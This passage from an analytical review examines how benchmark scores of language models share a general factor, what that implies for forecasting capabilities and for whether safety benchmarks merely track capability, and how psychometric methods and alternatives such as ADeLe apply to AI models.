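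|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast |

Pimpale and colleagues also estimated when scores would reach a fixed level. With much elicitation, they expected a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For a score of 1 on RE-Bench, the central estimate was December 2026, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so the forecast does little to narrow down the date.

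The backtest only weakly supports forecasts this far ahead. Some of its test periods lasted only two months, and each contained few leading models. Nearly all the data also came from models whose progress depended mainly on pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. By then, OpenAI's o1 had introduced models that reason at length before answering, so Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low.

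Elicitation may be a larger problem than the choice of component. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with simple software and 62% with the best public software. The model's general capability is the same in both cases, so no measure of it can explain the 29-point gap.

### Which safety tests track general capability

If the first component predicts a test's scores well, the test may add little information about a model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to AI safety benchmarks. They were concerned that a developer could train a larger model, see its "safety" scores rise, and present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety.

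Ren and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each safety benchmark and the first component of 12 capability benchmarks for 26 chat models. This component explained 71% of the variance in the capability scores. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, and called any correlation below 0.4 low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average.

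| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Knowledge of moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Hard questions for research on supervising AI | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Resisting older adversarial text | ANLI | 0.82 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three attack methods | −0.43 to −0.28 |
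| Social bias | Three benchmarks | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Not flattering the user's views | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −0.88 to −0.81 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The name of a benchmark's research area did not reliably predict whether it was one of them. For example, ANLI and the jailbreak tests both measure robustness to attack, but only ANLI scores rise with capability.

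The choice of formula can decide how strongly a calibration score correlates with accuracy. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure in which lower is better, is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first and 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 for the second, because it also rewards accuracy. Among chat models tested on MMLU, good Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20.

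These correlations are good evidence that larger models will do better on TruthfulQA or ETHICS without any special work on safety, but weaker evidence that the tests measure only capability. The models ranged widely in ability, from Qwen-1.5 0.5B to Mixtral 8x22B, and scores might correlate less with capability among leading models alone. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 26 models. A correlation of 0.33, the highest among the three bias benchmarks, is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. Ren and colleagues note that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

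### What the predictions assume

A forecast from the components assumes that capability will keep rising at a steady rate, that the relationship between the component and the task score will stay the same, and that scores will not reach a ceiling on either the task or the benchmarks used to compute the component.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how stable the relationship between compute and scores is over time. For each benchmark on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, they estimated the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of compute exceed. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, up to March 2025. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of later models above the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended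 2%. The boundary was fairly stable on these four benchmarks, although an error of two points could mean that twice as many models exceeded it as expected.

On the hardest problems in MATH, the best scores for a given amount of compute kept rising. Later models, including some from 2026, beat scores that had seemed near the limit based on earlier models with similar compute. A forecast based on compute would have been too low for maths, even though it worked for most of the other tests.

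Zhang and colleagues also repeated their analysis on principal components and found that only the first rose clearly with compute. Ruan and colleagues had found that the second and third generally rose too within a family. Across families, compute therefore predicts the first component reasonably well but the others poorly, perhaps because they depend more on what developers put in the training data.

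The same amount of compute can produce different mixtures of skills, depending on how developers divide it between model size and training data. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) estimates four skills from the scores of 285 models on 12 benchmarks, with separate effects for model size and amount of training data. Maths skill depended more on data, and common sense more on size. Within the range of the paper's data, the best use of 6.4 × 10²² FLOP for maths was a model with 0.7 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text). For common sense, it was a model with 71 billion parameters trained on 0.15 trillion tokens. Both results are at the edge of the allowed range, so the exact sizes mean little.

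Cai and colleagues also object that Ruan and colleagues' approach has too many family-specific slopes to estimate well. The objection applies only to predictions from compute, because predictions from benchmark scores don't use the family slopes. Cai and colleagues' model gives every family the same slopes and lets only the starting levels differ.

Their model gives a range for each prediction as well as a single number. They left large models out of the fit and predicted their scores using smaller models from the same families. Nearly all the true scores fell within the 95% intervals. The intervals were narrow for most benchmarks but wide for GPQA and MuSR, where scores do not rise consistently with model size. Most of the width came from variation in the scores themselves, so more data of the same kind would not narrow the intervals much.

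Some tasks are only weakly related to the first component. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) asked 35 base models to predict how people in different places answer survey questions. The first component of the models' scores on standard benchmarks explained 60% of the variation in accuracy for Canada but only 6% for Pakistan. The relationship was stronger for places whose largest cities appear more often in a sample of web training text.

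The type of task did not reliably indicate how well the component would predict scores either. When the models predicted people's choices in two psychology experiments on learning associations, the component explained 63% of the variation in scores for one experiment and none for the other. A researcher therefore needs scores from a range of models on a new task before using the component to forecast other models' scores on it.

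Ziems and colleagues' longer extrapolations also depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. For Myanmar, the lowest prediction error was 0.48, and they estimated that about 83 times more compute would bring it close to zero. That estimate assumes the error falls by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in compute, but the paper's scaling law is a power law, in which the error falls by a constant proportion. Under the power law, with the same slope of −0.25, 83 times more compute would leave an error of about 0.16.

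The first component has the advantage of combining tests of different difficulty. HellaSwag separates weak models and MMLU separates stronger ones, and together the eight benchmarks gave Ruan and colleagues a scale that worked across five orders of magnitude of compute. But a component stops rising once models approach the maximum score on all of its benchmarks. In their data, GPT-4 already scored 95% on HellaSwag and 96% on the school science test. Forecasters can switch to harder benchmarks, but this creates a different component, and they must re-estimate its trend and its links to other tasks. Elo ratings have no such ceiling, but they depend on which other models are in the comparison, so a rating of 1,300 may not mean the same thing two years later.

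## Whether the general factor is an ability of the models

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether the general factor in human test scores is a real ability. Spearman believed it was and described it as a kind of mental energy that people use in every test. Later researchers have suggested that the cause is the speed of mental processing or the efficiency of a particular brain network. Krakauer calls such a cause psychological g and distinguishes it from psychometric g, which is just the first component of the scores and could exist without any single cause.

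### Human g without a common cause

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores can correlate without a general ability. In his model, the mind has a very large number of small, independent processes, and each test score is the sum of a random selection of them. If one test draws on a fraction p₁ of the processes and another on a fraction p₂, their scores correlate at about √(p₁p₂) because they share some processes. A single general factor with loadings of √p₁ and √p₂ implies the same correlation. With ten tests that each draw on 80% of the processes, every pair correlates at 0.8 and the first component explains (1 + 9 × 0.8) / 10 = 82% of the variance.

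Two newer theories also explain the general factor without a common cause. In mutualism, abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because growth in one helps the others, as a better memory might help a child learn words. Process overlap theory holds that each test requires several mental processes and many tests share some of them, such as control of attention.

In human data the first component usually explains 40–60% of the variance, and Krakauer cites evidence that general factors from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95. Thomson's theory also predicts this high correlation, because two large sets of tests would draw on most of the same processes. For language models the first component often explains 75% or more of the variance, but this does not favour a single ability either, because models could have learned millions of separate facts and procedures from similar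 text, with better models learning more of them.

Researchers have therefore looked at what correlates with the general factor, beginning with model size. A correlation with size would not show whether the factor is an ability, because extra parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) might strengthen one ability that helps on every test or improve many separate skills at once.

### Model size

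Kearns argues that the general factor is mostly a proxy for size. For each of his 19 reasoning tasks, he fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count. Size explained 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task. When he subtracted the predictions from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains only part of the correlation.

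Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of scale. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B are nearly the same size, but Meta trained the newer model on about seven times as much text. Some of the remaining correlation may come from differences like this one.

Kearns also built a "structured capabilities" model, in which each factor is the sum of an effect of log size and a remainder that size does not predict. No single factor dominates in this model, although one did in his analysis of raw scores. Kearns concludes that size created the illusion of a dominant factor.

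His own intermediate results do not support this. The dominant factor had already split into three when he applied the corrected logit transform to the scores. Adding size afterwards changed the shares of the three largest factors by at most one percentage point. The model with size scores better on AIC and BIC, which weigh fit against complexity, but this mainly confirms that size helps to predict the factors.

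Kearns's prediction test is better evidence that the factors contain more than size. He left out one task at a time, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and fitted a line from those abilities to the scores of the weakest 80% of models on the missing task. He then predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared errors, on the logit scale, were:

| Predictor | Average test error |
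|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

Both methods that use the other tasks do far better than size alone. The gap between the two methods is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from one task, a puzzle about when a person could have visited a place. A more sensitive test, which compares the errors task by task, lowers p only to about 0.18.

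### Release date

A long span of release dates also strengthens the first component, since newer models tend to score higher across benchmarks. Krakauer measured this effect with 19 models and five benchmarks. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and analysed the deviations from the line. Release date explained 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark.

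Removing the time trend lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77% and the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71. All ten correlations stayed positive. A model that is better than others of its time on one benchmark therefore tends to be better on the rest, so the time trend cannot fully explain the correlations.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have begun to specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component explains 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% in the following six months, and 64% from September 2024. But the last period has only four models. With four models and four benchmarks, the first component would explain around 60% of the variance on average even if the scores were unrelated, so the 64% figure is almost no evidence of a weakening.

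The earlier drop is also uncertain, because the two periods have eight and seven models. The average correlation in the second period is 0.73, and with seven models a correlation of that size has a 95% interval from about zero to 0.96. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K were also approaching their maximum by then, which weakens correlations even if models are not specialising.

Another argument for specialisation uses the correlations between benchmarks that remain after subtracting the first component. Seven of the ten are negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer takes this to mean that gains in one skill come at the expense of another. Most of this effect is arithmetic. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so subtracting it leaves five deviations that sum to roughly zero for every model. If one deviation is positive, the others must be negative on balance. When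 five deviations have equal variances and sum to exactly zero, their average correlation is −1/4, whatever the models' abilities.

The correlations between individual pairs of benchmarks are more informative than their average. MATH and GPQA remain positively correlated (0.59), as do GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53). This suggests a modest difference between hard reasoning problems and more routine tasks, although this evidence also comes from only 19 models.

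### Related models

Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Treating them as independent makes the results look more precise than they are. The factors may also mostly describe differences between a few large model families.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares six factor structures using more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. It fits each structure to many random samples of questions, and the table shows the median results. AUC measures how well the factors predict answers left out of the fit, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

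| Structure | CFI | RMSEA | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| One general factor | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| General factor that acts through six benchmark factors | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Six correlated benchmark factors | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| General factor plus six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| General factor plus six correlated benchmark factors | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.58 |

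Hardy and colleagues prefer a bifactor model, which has a general factor and six uncorrelated benchmark factors. The version with correlated benchmark factors reproduces the correlations better, but it predicts new answers poorly, a sign of overfitting.

The bifactor model performs best, but only slightly. Six unrelated factors predict left-out answers almost as well, probably because a language model's other answers on the same benchmark are usually enough to predict the missing one. But they reproduce the correlations between benchmarks badly, so the data support some link between the factors. It is much less clear whether a general factor affects answers directly or through the benchmark factors. The indirect version is a restricted form of the bifactor model, so it can never fit better. Bifactor models also tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data, and Hardy and colleagues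 note that nobody has studied whether they do so for language models.

The comparison does not correct for related models. Hardy and colleagues partly correct for them when estimating how the factors depend on model size, by allowing for similarity between models from the same contributor. But they still treat two versions of one base model as independent if different people uploaded them.

In that analysis, ten times as many parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units and the factor specific to MMLU-Pro by 0.52. The other five benchmark factors changed by 0.13 or less. Larger models therefore do better on most of these benchmarks mainly through the general factor. Hardy and colleagues measure the reliability of a slope as

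reliability = β² / (β² + τ²),

where β is the average slope and τ² is the variance of the slope across conditions. It is 0.97 for the general factor and 0.53 for raw benchmark scores. The two figures are not directly comparable. For raw scores, τ² includes differences between benchmarks, contributors and types of model, while for the general factor it reflects differences between samples of questions. The link between the general factor and size is therefore stable whichever questions the researchers sample, but it may not be equally stable across kinds of model.

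The general factor also ranks the best models differently from the leaderboard's average score. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%, though about 90% of them stayed in the top 10%.

### Developers' choices

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one dimension dominates. The "deep" explanation is that a single ability determines performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it raises performance on all of them. The "contingent" explanation is that models have many separate abilities, each of which takes its own work to improve. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of these abilities at once and the scores rise together.

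The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Language models trained only to predict the next word of web text later beat specialised systems at many language tasks, which looks more like a deep ability.

Epoch AI treats its second component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. It gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on training data and practice environments for particular industries, since a deep ability would make much of that spending unnecessary. But developers might buy such data even if it also improved other skills.

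Hardy and colleagues' results also show that some skills depend on targeted training. Models with a chat template, a common sign of instruction tuning, scored 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of instruction following, and slightly lower on the general factor. The IFEval factor hardly changed with model size.

Epoch AI proposes separating the explanations by finding an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data and checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. A strong correlation would favour the deep explanation, because developers could not have worked on that skill directly. But outsiders do not know what is in the training data, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make skills look more separate than they are.

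Two earlier results come close to such a test. Scores on Haznitrama and colleagues' picture puzzles barely correlated with scores on standard benchmarks, and Ziems and colleagues found that general capability predicted accuracy on Canadian survey answers much better than on Pakistani ones. Both results fit the contingent explanation, but the puzzle result came from at most ten models. A weak correlation can also occur because a test is noisy or because nearly every model fails it.

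An experiment would give stronger evidence than any correlation. Developers could train copies of one model on different skills and measure how much each copy improves on the skills it was not trained on.

### Which methods carry over from human testing

Several psychometric tools work for language models because they depend on the structure of the data, not on what produced it. Error terms help keep the peculiarities of each benchmark out of the estimates of ability. Fit tests can reject a theory, as they did when Ilić and Gignac tried to apply a theory of four human abilities to models. The usual thresholds for good fit need care, though. Hardy and colleagues point out that researchers set them using samples of 200 to 500 people and fewer than 30 questions, and that with thousands of models even trivial errors can count as misfit.

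Psychologists also check a test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. Kearns describes two requirements. Maths benchmarks should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and more strongly than they correlate with, say, history quizzes (discriminant validity). A strong general factor makes discriminant validity hard to show. If maths scores predict history scores as well as they predict other maths scores, the scores give no evidence of a separate maths ability.

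Another check is whether the answers to any pairs of questions remain correlated after accounting for the factors. If some models often fail to put their answers in the required format, they will get many unrelated questions wrong together, and this may appear in a factor analysis as a lack of ability. Hardy and colleagues found such leftover correlations under all six structures.

Other assumptions of human testing fail for language models:

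- **Independent subjects from a stable population.** Models share ancestors and training text, and developers may release only the versions that score well. The population also changes within months. As the ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, points out, factor analysis cannot detect an ability that every model in the sample has, or one that every model lacks, because it does not contribute to the differences between them.
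- **Tests that the subjects have not trained for.** Developers know the main benchmarks and try to improve their scores on them. Two benchmarks may correlate because the same companies worked hard on both.
- **One order of difficulty.** Most people find the puzzles in ARC-AGI easy and do little better than guess on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, while many language models have shown the reverse pattern. A single scale cannot put both tests in the right order for humans and machines.

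A general factor from human tests and one from benchmarks may therefore have the same mathematical form but quite different causes. Krakauer's term "G-factor" and Ilić and Gignac's "artificial general ability" describe the form, and any likeness to human intelligence needs separate evidence.

### Measuring abilities without a general factor

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators can measure how well a model performs across a wide range of tasks without assuming any underlying intelligence. This is a reasonable way to decide which model to use, but the result depends on which tasks the evaluator includes and how much weight each one gets.

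Dhar and colleagues also want to know how success falls as tasks get harder, because two models with the same average may fail on different tasks. They define generality as 1/S, where S measures how widely a model's successes are spread over levels of difficulty. A model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond has S = 0.29, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 2 has S = 0.82, so the weaker model would, oddly, count as almost three times as general.

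ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", measures abilities separately on 18 scales defined in advance, including attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale has written guidelines for rating how much of the ability a question demands, from level 0 upwards. On most knowledge scales, level 3 corresponds to high school and level 5 to graduate study. A language model rates every question using these guidelines. A tested model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right.

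A model's level on ADeLe's scales stays the same when other models or benchmarks are added, and people can look up what the level means in the guidelines. In a factor analysis or the Epoch Capabilities Index, such additions can change every model's position.

The ADeLe Team also used the ratings to compare the abilities that 14 benchmarks tested with those their creators claimed to test. For nine benchmarks, including the LSAT and SAT exams, the two lists of abilities had nothing in common. The closest match was for SciBench, a set of science problems, where the lists named five abilities between them and shared two. These results depend on ADeLe's definitions of the abilities, so a poor match may sometimes mean only that the creators used the words differently.

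ADeLe can predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. Across 15 models, the average AUC was 0.82 for new questions from familiar tasks and 0.80 for questions from tasks the predictor had not seen. The small drop suggests that the scales measure something that carries over between tasks. However, the 15 models are old by current standards, with OpenAI's o1 among the strongest, and the ADeLe Team has called for new versions suited to more capable models and agents.

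Good predictions do not show that the 18 abilities are separate parts of a model. The ADeLe Team reports that the initial choice of scales matters little, as long as researchers test how well the scales predict and keep the relevant ones. The 18 scores could also correlate strongly across models, which would again raise the question of what causes a general factor. Because the guidelines describe difficulty in human terms, such as years of schooling, a question with a low difficulty rating may still be hard for a machine.
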